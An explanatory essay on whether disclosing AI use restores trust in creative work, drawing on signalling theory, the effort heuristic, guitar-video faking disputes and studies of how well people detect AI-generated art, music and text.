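# Can honest disclosure of AI use restore trust in skilled work?

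## What do people trust when they trust skilled work?

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, music or computer code in response to a written request. People can present work that it largely made, and audiences and buyers often cannot tell. One common proposal is disclosure, in which makers state that they used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2026) note in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that organisations have begun to encourage disclosure and that some, for example in academic research, require it. Supporters hope that openness will earn trust, but whether it does depends a good deal on what one means by trust.

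Suppose an illustrator keeps an online portfolio of thirty pictures, mostly animals in landscapes, with a few lines about herself. A small publisher looking for someone to illustrate a children's book finds the page. Nobody at the publisher has met her, so they have only the pictures and whatever she chooses to write beside them.

### Three judgments about one portfolio

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The publisher becomes vulnerable when it pays a deposit and announces a publication date for drawings it cannot watch her make. It has nothing at stake when it only likes the fox on her front page, so that is not yet trust. Hiring her does not always require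 trust either. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when outside controls remove the risk, and a contract that holds back all payment until delivery comes close to removing it.

Before it takes the risk, the publisher has to judge the work's value, the maker's ability and her honesty about how she made it. To judge her ability, it has to ask whether she could do it again with, say, the same fox seen from behind, in the rain, with the paws redrawn because the editor disliked them.

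Ability and honesty are qualities of the person. They roughly match ability and integrity, two of the three qualities on which Mayer and colleagues think trustworthiness rests. The third is benevolence, or goodwill towards the trusting party beyond any profit motive. They expect it to matter more as a relationship goes on, so it plays little part between strangers. In their account, ability is specific to a domain, so a superb draughtsman may be hopeless with clients. The qualities can also vary independently. For example, a publisher may think the illustrator gifted but dishonest.

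Integrity in this sense is wider than honesty, because it means keeping to principles the observer finds acceptable. An art director who regards image generators as a kind of theft will see an illustrator as having less integrity for using one, however frankly she admits it. That reaction is about legitimacy, the perception that a way of working is proper and normal in its setting.

Now suppose she adds a line under the fox: "I used AI for the backgrounds." The publisher will probably rate her honesty higher, since she volunteered something she could have kept quiet. Persuasion research from the 1950s, reviewed by Mayer and colleagues, held that listeners watch for a speaker's motive to lie, and she has no obvious motive to invent this. But the publisher will probably rate her ability lower, because the misty forest behind the fox is no longer evidence that she can paint forests. A suspicious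 viewer may also start to wonder whether she painted the fox herself.

Disclosing AI use is likely, but not certain, to lower perceived ability. Schilke and Reimann observe that people can see AI use either as adding to someone's capability or as over-reliance on the tool. A publisher that wants sixty backgrounds by Friday may be looking for the skill she has just disclosed. Usually, though, disclosure raises perceived honesty and lowers perceived ability, which makes any single score for "trust" hard to interpret. A small drop in the score could hide a large gain in perceived honesty and a slightly larger loss in perceived ability.

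### Why a finished picture used to be evidence

Nobody can see skill directly, so the publisher infers it from the portfolio, and for a long time that inference was sound. The standard explanation comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can learn anything from the qualifications applicants choose to acquire, given that every applicant wants to look good. He concluded that a signal, such as a qualification, distinguishes more able applicants from less able ones only if the more able can acquire it more easily.

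Spence's numerical example applies to portfolios with little change. Suppose weak illustrators are worth 1 to a publisher and strong ones 2. Building a portfolio of quality *y* costs a weak illustrator *y* and a strong one *y*/2, counting time and frustration as costs. The publisher pays 2 to anyone whose portfolio reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. An illustrator who builds no portfolio gets 1. A weak illustrator who reaches the threshold nets 2 − *y\**, which is less than 1 if *y\** is above 1. A strong one nets 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups completely. The publisher's belief that good portfolios come from strong illustrators is then correct, because paying according to that belief gives weak illustrators a reason not to try to reach the threshold.

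This is what economists mean by a costly signal, though the name is slightly misleading, because expense alone doesn't make a signal informative. A smart website costs a weak illustrator as much as a strong one, so it doesn't show how well either can draw. The psychologist Tom Stafford writes in *When trusted signals collapse* that a signal lasts only if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest, a rule biologists also use. The illustrator need not have thought of her fox as a signal, and may have drawn it simply because she liked drawing foxes.

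If the threshold is 1.5 and a generator can fill a portfolio of that quality for 0.1, no matter who uses it, every illustrator will find it worthwhile to make one. The portfolio then no longer separates strong illustrators from weak ones, and a publisher that cannot tell the pictures apart can offer only the average pay, which is 1.5 if half the illustrators are weak. The strong illustrator is not worse off in this toy case, because her pay falls by 0.5 but she saves 0.65 in work. The publisher, however, wanted a particular skill for the book and now has to choose at random. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that the same has happened to freelancers' job proposals, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests it has happened to the descriptions programmers attach to their code.

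Spence's example also treats skill as fixed, but people learn to draw foxes by drawing thirty of them. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models early work as both building skill and advertising it. When AI output is cheap, the least able workers in the model buy their whole signal, so they do none of the work themselves and don't learn from it. The most able often work harder than before, because they must produce something even better to stand out from those who buy. That extra effort disappears only when AI output becomes very cheap.

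### Why saying so is not the same kind of evidence

If viewers can no longer tell from a picture who drew it, the illustrator can tell them. But typing "I drew all of this by hand" takes five seconds whether or not it is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication.

Whether to believe what people say about their work depends largely on whether they would gain by lying. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) criticize economists for swinging between assuming that talk generally works and assuming that it is never credible, and they reject both views. Honest and dishonest illustrators alike want the publisher to believe "I drew all of this by hand", so the claim does little to help the publisher tell them apart. Hardly anyone gains by falsely admitting to using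 AI for the backgrounds, so the publisher can believe that admission, though only about the backgrounds.

When an illustrator says "I used AI for the backgrounds," it is credible that she used AI at least that much. It is much less credible that she used it for nothing else, because someone who generated the entire picture might willingly admit to the backgrounds. Her statement also implies that she made the fox in the picture herself, and that claim is as weak as any other statement about authorship that anyone could easily make.

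Reputation and the possibility of checking can make such statements more credible. Spence deliberately studied people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate reporting, and a beginner with a new portfolio fits that description. An illustrator with ten years of returning clients could lose them if she were caught lying. If the publisher can ask for her working files, she also risks having a false statement exposed.

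### The effort behind the work

In practice, how people think a picture was made affects how much they value it. The best-known reason is the effort heuristic, the habit of judging how good something is by how much effort seems to lie behind it. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt named it in 2004. They showed people a poem and told some of them that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that it had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the same poem more highly and put a higher price on it. With two abstract paintings, people tended to prefer whichever one they believed had taken about a day over the one they believed had taken four hours, and self-described art experts relied on this information as much as novices did. In a test with medieval armour, the effect was stronger when the photograph was blurry, which fits the idea that people rely on effort when they cannot easily judge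 quality.

Judging work by the effort behind it has some basis as a rule of thumb. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychology, points out that longer work usually does produce better work, other things being equal, and that the rule fails mainly when inspiration comes quickly. But the evidence that people judge work this way is less solid than its fame suggests. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists a 2023 replication by Ziano and colleagues that supported the painting result but initially did not find the poem result. A revised second test of the poem result was mixed.

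The habit of inferring quality from effort also depends on what people think good art requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from long hours. Arielli (2024), in *Effort in Aesthetic Appreciation*, shows that the talent view has a long tradition, recalling the Renaissance ideal of *sprezzatura*, in which the master makes a hard thing look easy and visible strain suggests a lack of talent. Arielli also distinguishes actual effort from perceived effort, which is the only kind an audience can respond to. An illustrator who hid her labour once looked brilliant, but now she may look as though she used AI.

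Effort can also matter in a way that closer inspection of the picture would not remove. *Art and authenticity* reports experiments that asked people about originals and perfect duplicates. The results support the idea that people value an original more partly because they see it as a performance by its maker. If the publisher uses hours only as a clue to quality, examining the fox more closely could serve instead. But for a collector who values the fox as something a person did, learning that a machine made it changes what they are buying, even if every brushstroke is the same.

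### How much AI, and who reveals it

"I used AI" covers an enormous range. For the illustrator it might run like this, from the lightest use to the heaviest:

| What she has the AI do | What the picture is still evidence of |
|---|---|
| Check the spelling of her captions | All of her drawing |
| Suggest layouts, which she then draws | Her drawing, though not her sense of composition |
| Paint backgrounds behind her figures | The figures |
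| Produce a full draft that she paints over | Her corrections, if anyone can pick them out |
| Generate fifty pictures, from which she chooses one | Her taste and her way with a request |
| Generate one picture, which she posts as it comes | Very little |

The disclosure in Stafford's newsletter is a real example from near the top of this range. According to it, Stafford writes all the words, Google's Gemini checks spelling and grammar, and on this occasion Gemini also answered a technical question about a paper. At the bottom of the range, the illustrator can still say that the idea was hers. She may get less credit for this than she hopes, since Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) found that people give more credit to whoever carries out a work than to whoever thought of it. A bare "made with AI" leaves the audience to guess which row applies, and they may guess one that gives the person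 too little credit.

Disclosure is one of several ways an audience can learn about AI use. A human-made claim states that the maker used no AI or only trivial amounts. A certification mark is a logo that an organisation licenses to works that meet its stated rule on AI use, and it is about as reliable as that organisation's checking. Process evidence consists of drafts, recordings, project files or live performance, such as the illustrator's pencil sketches or an afternoon of drawing foxes at a book fair while people watch. The prompts that Stafford's declaration offers to supply on request are also process evidence. Exposure happens when somebody else reveals the AI use. It can give the publisher the same facts about the illustrator's ability as disclosure would, but it leads the publisher to doubt her honesty rather than trust it. A great deal of work carries no statement about AI use at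 all.

### What "restoring trust" would mean

Asking whether disclosure restores trust therefore means asking several questions, including whom people are to trust and what they are to trust them about. A frank caption might help this illustrator without increasing trust in illustrators with online portfolios in general. It can also convince a publisher that she is honest while leaving the publisher unsure that she can draw a forest.

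The answer depends just as much on what disclosure is compared with. "Restore" suggests a comparison with the time before image generators, when the portfolio itself was good evidence. But the illustrator deciding what to write under her fox has different alternatives. She can stay silent, and may or may not be found out, or she can claim, truly or falsely, that she drew everything. Disclosing AI use could leave her worse off than if she stayed silent and was never found out, but much better off than if she stayed silent and was exposed.

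## How did social media come to reward skill that was not exercised?

Several years before anyone could generate a convincing clip of a person playing, guitarists on social media had to choose between disclosing how they made their videos and staying silent at the risk of exposure. Their arguments took off in 2019 over short videos of a player, often alone in a bedroom, performing something very fast and clean. As with the illustrator's fox, viewers take such a clip as evidence that its maker has the skill, but someone who can't play the part can make one in several ways.

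### How to fake a guitar clip

Miming is the mildest method. The guitarist records the part first, perhaps keeping the best of several takes, then films their hands following the recording. They played everything the viewer hears, but not while the camera was running. In Guitar World's *You better be ready to prove it’s something you can do* (2025), the guitarist Charlie Robbins says he usually works this way because well-shot video is part of his brand. When commenters doubt him, he posts raw footage of the same riffs.

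Speeding up a recording is more serious. Someone who plays a run of sixteenth notes at 120 beats per minute is playing eight notes a second. If they use software to speed the recording up by a quarter without changing the pitch, the run comes out at ten notes a second, which they may never have managed. Their vibrato, the small wobble in pitch that a player adds by hand, also speeds up and can give the trick away. Jack Gardiner, a UK-based guitar teacher, demonstrated the method in a 2019 video. According to Guitar World's *Are your favorite Instagram guitarists faking their incredible technique?*, he pointed out that many suspicious clips have a shimmering reverb, which hides such oddities.

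A guitar track can also be made without anyone playing. A guitarist can type the notes into Guitar Pro, a notation program, export them as MIDI (a list of instructions for which note to sound when) and run the result through software that imitates an amplifier. According to Edwards (2025) in *An overview of a recent YouTube scandal and the ethics of miming*, programmed guitar usually has an audible digital quality. But shifting the pitch or stretching the timing of a real performance leaves similar traces, so a listener who hears them can't tell whether the guitar was programmed or played and then edited.

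Alexander Vallejo, a music academic who studies virtuoso guitarists, defines faking by the intent to make an audience believe in abilities you don't have. By that definition, the guitarist with the sped-up run is faking and Robbins isn't. The definition doesn't cover lesser deceptions, such as miming to your own recording under the title "live". A player who does this doesn't misrepresent their ability but does mislead viewers about what they are watching.

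### The disputes, 2019 to 2026

Manuel Gardner Fernandes, then a 24-year-old student in Mannheim, suffered most in the 2019 row. He recalls in Guitar World's *Manuel Gardner Fernandes* that a video about fake guitarists opened with a sped-up piece in his style, and that commenters assumed it was about him. Then Jared Dines, a popular guitar YouTuber, included him in a video on the same subject. Guitarists he admired wrote to say they were disappointed, and he worried that his business partners would leave. He answered that he pre-recorded some videos but had never sped one up, and he released live clips. Dines withdrew his video.

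The same video implied that Lucas Mann of the metal band Rings of Saturn mimed some of his parts on stage. Mann published his raw guitar tracks and concert audio straight from the mixing desk. Guitar World reported that Dines partly backed down, saying he had never accused Mann of speeding anything up and had only meant that playing that seems too perfect is probably edited. Seeming too perfect is a poor test for fakery, because the very best players are among the most likely to fail it, along with the fakers.

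In April 2025 the YouTuber Danny Sapko accused Giacomo Turra, an Italian funk guitarist with more than 700,000 Instagram followers, of performing other guitarists' solos and arrangements as his own and selling transcriptions of them. Hearing Things' *The Great Instagram Jazz Guitar Plagiarism Scandal* compares two videos of the same solo over a Stevie Wonder song. Marco Baldi, who had about 5,000 followers, uploaded the first in 2022, and it was dimly lit and slightly out of focus. Turra uploaded his a year later, with the same self-satisfied nod in the middle, but he wore fashionable clothes, played a prettier guitar and had smiling friends around him.

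Turra apologised and said he had credited the artists, but not visibly enough. Guitar World's *One of the most unbelievable things I’ve ever seen in music* reports that he denied selling their arrangements. The retailer Andertons took down an interview with him, and D'Angelico, which made his signature guitar, removed his pages. Then Rick Beato, who runs one of the largest music channels on YouTube, said he had filmed Turra some months earlier but shelved the video because "he couldn’t play well enough", as quoted by Guitar World.

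A musician can steal a solo and play it superbly, so copying doesn't show a lack of skill. Beato's remark did more damage to Turra's standing as a player than the plagiarism could have done alone. It depended on an afternoon in a studio with someone who knew what to ask for, and viewers of the clips had no access to that session.

By contrast, nobody seriously disputes that Marcin Patrzałek, a Polish acoustic guitarist who performs as Marcin, can play. Late in 2025 Cameron Fernandez, a classical guitar teacher, challenged a caption at the end of one of Marcin's music videos, which said that the bass line, the percussion and a rapid melody "were performed at the same time on one instrument". Fernandez argued that the melody was a separate layer. Marcin replied by playing the piece in a hotel room in front of a phone. Guitar World's *What constitutes “fake” guitar playing?* (2026) quotes Fernandez,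 who objected only to the caption, as answering that most of the playing was real and that Marcin had every right to layer guitars.

The Japanese guitarist Ichika Nito faced a similar accusation when a YouTube channel called Jacobra Records analyzed a 2019 clip and accused him of miming. Ian's album review *Ichika Nito* says it looks bad to title a video "Live Performance" when the sound isn't live. In 2026, Nito played the same piece in one unedited take for The First Take, a Japanese channel built around single takes. Guitar World's *The concept is simple. Capture a performance in a single take* notes stray overtones and imperfect bends, and concludes that he can play what he posts. That conclusion is fair, and the performance restores belief in his ability, but it can't show how he made the 2019 video or settle the question about the title.

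### Why a clip pays even if nobody played it

Vallejo and his colleague Jan-Peter Herbst attribute much of this to where guitarists now perform. Herbst says people rarely accused players of faking in the 1980s because players were on stage every day and gave masterclasses within a few feet of their audience. Eddie Van Halen could have used studio tricks on his solo "Eruption", but in concert the band stopped and everybody heard him play it. Now touring costs more, streaming dominates, and many guitarists, some of whom have hardly released a full song, find that making videos in their bedrooms is the most viable career.

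A record used to lead to a concert, where the buyer could check whether the musician could really play, but a clip mostly leads to another clip. A publisher that hires an illustrator because of a faked drawing will find out when the commissioned drawings are due, whereas somebody scrolling past a guitar solo never asks to hear it again in a different key. By the end of the clip, the guitarist already has the viewer's attention and can turn it into money. *Rock Guitar Virtuosos* (Herbst and Vallejo, 2023) describes players who make a living by selling lessons, tablature, merchandise and equipment online as well as music.

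Feats that look impossible hold attention. Marcin's videos nearly always pass a million views, and he explains in Gulf News' *Marcin*, an interview with the AFP news agency, that people who hear something and wonder how it can be done will want to know more. He also calls this a problem, because fast, technical playing gets repetitive and he would like to change, but he wants millions of people to see what he posts.

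Quarrels hold attention too. Herbst suspects that social media algorithms favour controversial material because of the reactions it gets. Robbins finds that the videos in which he answers a doubter tend to do better than his others, and Guitar Player's *Real or Fake?!* (2022) reports that the 2019 accusations brought Fernandes many new viewers, many of whom became fans. These are impressions from people in the trade, none of whom measured how a platform ranks faked clips against honest ones. Still, they suggest that an accusation can benefit both the accuser and the accused if the accused can really play.

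The pressure to post regularly also encourages editing. Vallejo describes players under constant pressure to post, to make each video look good and to push further than last time. The same player has to compose, produce, promote, teach and run a business as well as practise. Tasks such as lighting a video take time away from practice, and editing gives them a clean run this week. Edwards adds that once one creator edits, the edited version becomes the benchmark for everyone else, so people who can play well feel they have to touch up their performances too. He thinks this puts some young musicians off altogether. Others take the doctored recording for a real one, practise until they match it and become extraordinarily good.

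Herbst and Vallejo's virtuosos face listeners who expect both perfection and authenticity, and these demands conflict. Editing is the easiest way to achieve perfection, but it is also the quickest way to lose authenticity. Commenters pick at mistakes that players leave in, and when players edit them out, commenters say that human hands aren't that perfect. David Gardiner, a musician quoted in Guitar World's *In music videos, we all know it’s just miming* (2026), blames the critics. He thinks that years of nitpicking in comment sections wore down guitarists' confidence, and that the same people now complain about the result.

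Watching a lot of clips may also make viewers worse judges of difficulty. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) asked about a thousand people online how likely they were to succeed, at the first attempt, in pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had watched a five-second video of the trick once rated their chances at 3.12 on average, while those who had watched it 20 times rated theirs at 3.91. Reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds made no significant difference, nor did having more time to think. In further experiments with darts, the moonwalk and an online game, repeated watching raised people's expectations without improving their performance. Kardas and O'Brien attribute this to viewers learning what the steps are but not how they feel. People who had watched juggling became less confident after holding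 the pins.

If this carries over to guitar, a viewer who has seen five hundred fast solos will overestimate how close they are to playing a merely good one, and players will need something more extreme to impress them. This is a guess, because Kardas and O'Brien asked people about their own ability, not the performer's. Even after 20 viewings, the average person rated their chances below the middle of the scale. Many of the loudest accusers are also guitarists, who know from experience how the strings feel.

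### What generative AI changed

The older tricks mostly require some skill. A guitarist who mimes had to record the part, and one who steals a solo has to choose a good one and learn to mime to it convincingly. Generative AI removed most of the need for skill. It also made it easier to fake the process of making a work, which matters because artists accused of using AI had started to respond with recordings of themselves at work.

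In July 2024 Boing Boing described Paints-Undo, a family of models that takes a finished image and produces a sequence of steps that might have led to it. The steps can include sketching, inking, shading, flipping the canvas and even changing the whole idea partway through. Its developers presented it as a way to study how people draw, so that later tools would suit artists better. Boing Boing's writer thought a more obvious use was faking time-lapses, which people were asking artists for to check for AI. The writer doubted that it would work well for this, because a long sequence has many more images in which to spot a mistake.

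The term "eraser artists" appears in a YouTube video that Mohammed Agbadi uploaded on 14 September 2025, about a trend among artists on TikTok. Five days later, O'Toole (2025) shared the term with the American Dialect Society's mailing list in *Art TikTok's trend of eraser artists* and explained the method. The supposed artist covers a finished digital picture with layers that show rougher and rougher versions of it, then records themselves erasing the layers so that a face seems to emerge from large blobs of colour. The video plays forwards throughout, and the hand movements are real. The method needs no special model, because although the picture underneath may come from an image generator, a stolen painting or a traced photograph would work as well. Agbadi says that the use of the eraser is something people have alleged.

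Before generative AI, Eördögh reported in *Can you really draw a girl from scratch in Photoshop?* on a time-lapse that drew 400,000 views by appearing to show someone painting a lifelike woman from nothing. Hundreds of commenters concluded that the artist had painted over a photograph and played the recording backwards. They noticed that the hair took very few strokes and that the artist had hidden the layers.

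Generated video can show skilled work that nobody did. In *Prebunk*, an August 2026 fact-check, Thompson examines clips that appear to show film crews blowing up miniature tankers and crashing model planes in front of a blue screen. No such sets existed. The clips have errors, such as a lorry cab that vanishes as it explodes and crew members who all look alike. One of the accounts behind them had posted animated fruit and then parents with toddlers before it turned to special effects, and another had been publishing "insect wars". Whoever runs these accounts can drop film-making and lose nothing, whereas a guitarist who cheats has a reputation among guitarists to lose.

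Some fake videos also show skill that someone did exercise, but mislead viewers about who. Sophie Burrell, a British guitarist, found her own video on TikTok with the same room, guitar and movements, but with a generated woman in her place. Guitar World's *It was identical. Same room, same guitar, same movements* (2026) collects similar stories from other players, nearly all of them women. Some of the fake accounts lead viewers to pornography or ask them for money. Mari Zaghete, a Brazilian guitarist, thinks performance videos are easy to steal because viewers focus on the music and the hands more than on the person. The fakes also harm musicians who never faked anything. Becky Baldwin, who has toured and recorded for almost 15 years, says she now gets lumped in with them.

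Companies can also end up promoting skill that was not exercised. In the summer of 2026, guitarists accused the string maker D'Addario of using AI-generated music in a product demonstration. The company denied it and shared a project file supplied by the track's creator. When listeners found that the file didn't match the finished track, D'Addario blamed automatic mixing and mastering tools, which could not have changed the melody and tempo. According to Guitar World's *D’Addario admits generative AI was used in controversial string demo video*, the company finally admitted that someone had regenerated the original track with Suno Studio, a music generator, and said it had been given false information. If that is right, the company, much like its audience, had relied on the creator's word and a file it had not checked.

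TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* describes a trade in the opposite direction, which it calls "human washing". An artist who accepts such a commission exercises skill in carrying it out, but a machine made the original picture.

### Did social media cause this?

People were certainly rewarded for skill they had not exercised before social media. Politicians have long put their names to ghostwritten books, and bands routinely mimed on early television. All of the Red Hot Chili Peppers except their singer mimed at the 2014 Super Bowl. One difference from social media is that television audiences had other chances to hear those bands. A reader who answered Guitar World's question about fake playing suggested another difference, which is that musicians on television often had no choice about miming, while musicians on Instagram do.

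Accusations of faked skill have arisen in fields that have little in common besides social media, which is some evidence that the platforms are to blame. Stubblebine, in *This Influencer Is Being Accused Of Faking Her Painting "Talents"*, describes a painter whose critics noticed that the palette in her hand stayed the same over months of photographs. She replied with close-up footage of herself painting details. *Even stronger or just faker than last time?* (2022), a conference paper on fitness YouTubers, starts from a 2020 accusation that one of them had used fake weights to make his training programmes look effective.

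Nobody in these disputes can say how common any of this is. The evidence is mostly accusations, which leave out the fakes that nobody suspected. Accusers also choose famous players who do astonishing things, and several of those players turned out to be able to do them. Some unsuspected fakes may have come to light when TikTok faced a shutdown in the United States and some creators confessed, apparently thinking that it no longer mattered. Passionfruit's *TikTok Secrets Exposed* mentions Lexi Hidalgo, a fitness influencer with 2.7 million followers, who said she had never finished the workouts she posted early on. She later explained that she had done them off camera.

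Herbst's comparison with the 1980s has a similar weakness, because it concerns how often people accused guitarists of cheating, not how often guitarists cheated. Sceptics in 1985 had no online comment sections in which to make accusations, and Herbst thinks the prominence of fake news has made people readier to doubt what they see. Live performance does not remove all doubt either. Dines's suspicion of Mann was about concerts, and Turra was a touring musician as well as an influencer. Most plausibly, social media increased the reward for looking skilled and removed many of the occasions on which someone would have checked. Confirming this would require comparing honest and doctored clips by similar players to see whether platforms spread the doctored ones further.

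### Who owes the audience a disclaimer?

Vallejo proposes that players post their videos with disclaimers. Most of the critics in 2019 wanted something similar. They did not object to speeding up guitar as a way of composing, provided the player admitted to it and nobody was led to think the part was playable.

Spiro Dussias, a guitarist whom commenters also accuse of faking, disagrees. He says artists owe their audience nothing and may keep as much mystery as they like, just as nobody expects Ariana Grande to say how much her vocals were tuned. For some musicians, he says, editing and production are part of the art. But he thinks players should be ready to prove technique so extreme that it looks unnatural, and that anyone who claims to be showing real technique has to back it up.

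His comparison with pop singing works because listeners expect tuning on a pop record. They have no settled expectation about a bedroom video, which looks like someone sitting down to play. The guitarist Andy Wood therefore judges a video by how it is presented. He thinks anyone may mime in a music video, but a player who presents something as a live performance when it isn't crosses a line. Wood's rule would have let Marcin layer as many guitars as he liked if he had left off the caption.

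Dussias's exception also covers more than it seems to. If extreme technique is what spreads, much of the guitar playing people see online falls under it. In those cases, he and Vallejo differ mainly over whether the player should speak up beforehand or wait for someone to ask. Dussias himself advises anyone doing something new on the guitar to share raw footage regularly, and most of what he posts is close-up video from his phone. Robbins is open about miming in his videos, but that hasn't stopped commenters from calling him a fake.

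## What do audiences assume when a work carries no label?

Robbins tells people how he films, but most makers say nothing about their methods, so audiences have to judge whether a person made a work. They can examine it and consider what the maker's silence means.

### Can people tell by looking or listening?

Audiences mostly can't tell whether an unlabeled work was made by AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy was generally close to chance. Text was the hardest, with only 2 of 24 estimates clearly above 50%, compared with 3 of 7 for images and all 3 for voices. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges rather than the number of judgments, and a dozen of the studies had fewer than 25 judges, so a modest real ability would have been hard to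 distinguish from luck. Accuracy averaged 58% on texts that readers use to assess the writer, such as application statements and academic manuscripts, and evaluators often thought the AI-generated ones were better.

Results for music are similar. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from 308 people who heard pairs of songs, one by an independent musician and one that someone had made with the music generator Suno and shared online. Listeners identified the AI song 53% of the time when the songs were paired at random, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time when the two songs closely resembled each other.

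The streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of 9,000 people had failed a test with two AI tracks and one real one. It didn't explain what counted as failing. If passing meant getting all three right, someone who tossed a coin for each track would pass one time in eight, so a 3% pass rate would be worse than guessing. Deezer also promotes itself as the service that tags AI music, so it has an interest in reporting a striking number. Its survey is more useful on what listeners assume. Of those who used streaming services, 58% believed theirs had never recommended fully AI-generated music, and another 25% weren't sure. On Deezer itself, such music makes up about a third of daily uploads but only about 0.5% of streams. Deezer listeners who assume a person made the song they're hearing are therefore usually right, even if they couldn't hear the difference.

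People are better at recognizing AI images in some tests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that 1,664 people distinguished AI portraits from real photographs with an average accuracy of 85.2%, although on phones accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-made, so anyone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), people picked out the AI image 75.2% of the time when it appeared beside a human work, but the rate ranged from 50% to 93.5% across pairs.

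Someone looking at the illustrator's fox has no second fox to compare it with, and usually nobody has asked them to judge who drew it. Such a prompt made a difference in one small study of text chats that Ramos reviewed. People who were warned that they might be chatting with a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned.

Experience also helps people recognise AI work. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI content became harder to distinguish from real content over the preceding year. In *Creative destruction* (2026), buyers of computer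 games thought it 59.3% likely that AI had designed the AI-made games and 58.2% likely that it had designed the human-made ones.

### People credit what they like to a person

People who can't tell whether a human or AI made a work still form a belief about it, and that belief is related to how much they like the work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in autumn 2024. The test showed readers 50 pictures, of which 24 were well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustration, and 26 were AI images from people who make AI art. The organiser had screened out AI images with obvious defects such as malformed hands. The 11,123 participants judged whether a human or AI had made each picture, and most then named a favourite. The median score was 60%. On average, they judged 63% of the human pictures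 and 42% of the AI pictures to be human-made.

Respondents called their own favourite human 76.6% of the time, whereas other people called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. Some people say "human" more readily than others, and some pictures look human to almost everyone, so Chen and colleagues allowed for both with this equation:

Hᵢⱼ = βFᵢⱼ + αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

H is 1 if person *i* called picture *j* human, and F is 1 if that picture was the person's favourite. The term α accounts for the person's general readiness to say "human", γ accounts for how human the picture looks to everyone, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Among the 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite, β was 22.1 percentage points, meaning that people were that much more likely to call a picture human when it was their favourite than their habits and the picture's general appearance would predict.

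The link was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5.3 to 38.1 points. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human ones (22.4), so it can't come only from people loving famous paintings they recognise. Among respondents who had seen none of the pictures before, it was 22.6 points. About 20 points remained when Chen and colleagues compared each favourite only with pictures that tended to draw the same verdicts from the same people, so the link owes little to any tendency some people may have to take every picture in a style they like for human work.

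AI made 55.6% of people's favourite pictures and 52.2% of the others they judged, so liking a picture did not indicate who had made it. The most popular picture, a riverside café, was AI-made, but 69% of respondents thought a human had made it.

The test also asked people for their opinion of AI art "on an artistic level", from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive):

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Of those, believed it human-made | Whole group: favourite AI-made and believed human-made | Link between favourite and "human" (points) |
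|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 37% | 24.8 |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% | 24.7 |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% | 22.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% | 21.0 |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 34% | 16.6 |

People who loathed AI art chose AI pictures less often, but when they did choose one, they were more likely to believe that a person had made it. This is partly because the AI pictures they chose also looked human to other people. On average, 54% of other respondents called those pictures human, against 38% for the AI pictures that enthusiasts chose. But even when both groups chose the same picture, people who loathed AI art were 8.9 percentage points more likely than enthusiasts to call it human. Their overall accuracy of 63.9% was the highest of the five groups, yet they identified an AI-made favourite as AI only 20% of the time. The survey asked for opinions after the test, so judging the pictures may have shaped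 some of those opinions.

People's expertise and how they judged the art made little difference to the link. It was about as strong among people who looked for errors such as extra fingers (23.4 points) as among people who said they had judged good or creative art to be human (23.8). It was 22.8 points among people who called art their job or greatest passion. It was only 7.4 points among the 63 people who said this of AI art, but that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

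In the art test, people named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen it from the ones they already believed humans had made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalyzed a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery in which people gave their ratings first. In one part, 230 people read ten poems without authors' names. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the rest in the styles of five other poets. Readers rated each poem on 14 qualities and then guessed whether a human had written it.

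Readers were right 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they took the AI poems for human more often (61%) than the human ones (55%). They also rated the AI poems higher, at 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18 for the human poems. In this set, a high rating was therefore some reason to suspect AI, but readers were more likely to call a poem human the higher they rated its quality, by 11.5 percentage points for each extra point.

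Another 466 people read the poems with an attribution. Those who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those who were told an AI program had written them, although the poets' fame may account for some of that difference. Readers who saw no attribution rated poems they believed were written by humans 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were written by AI. Readers' guesses were therefore associated with about as large a difference in ratings as explicit labels produced.

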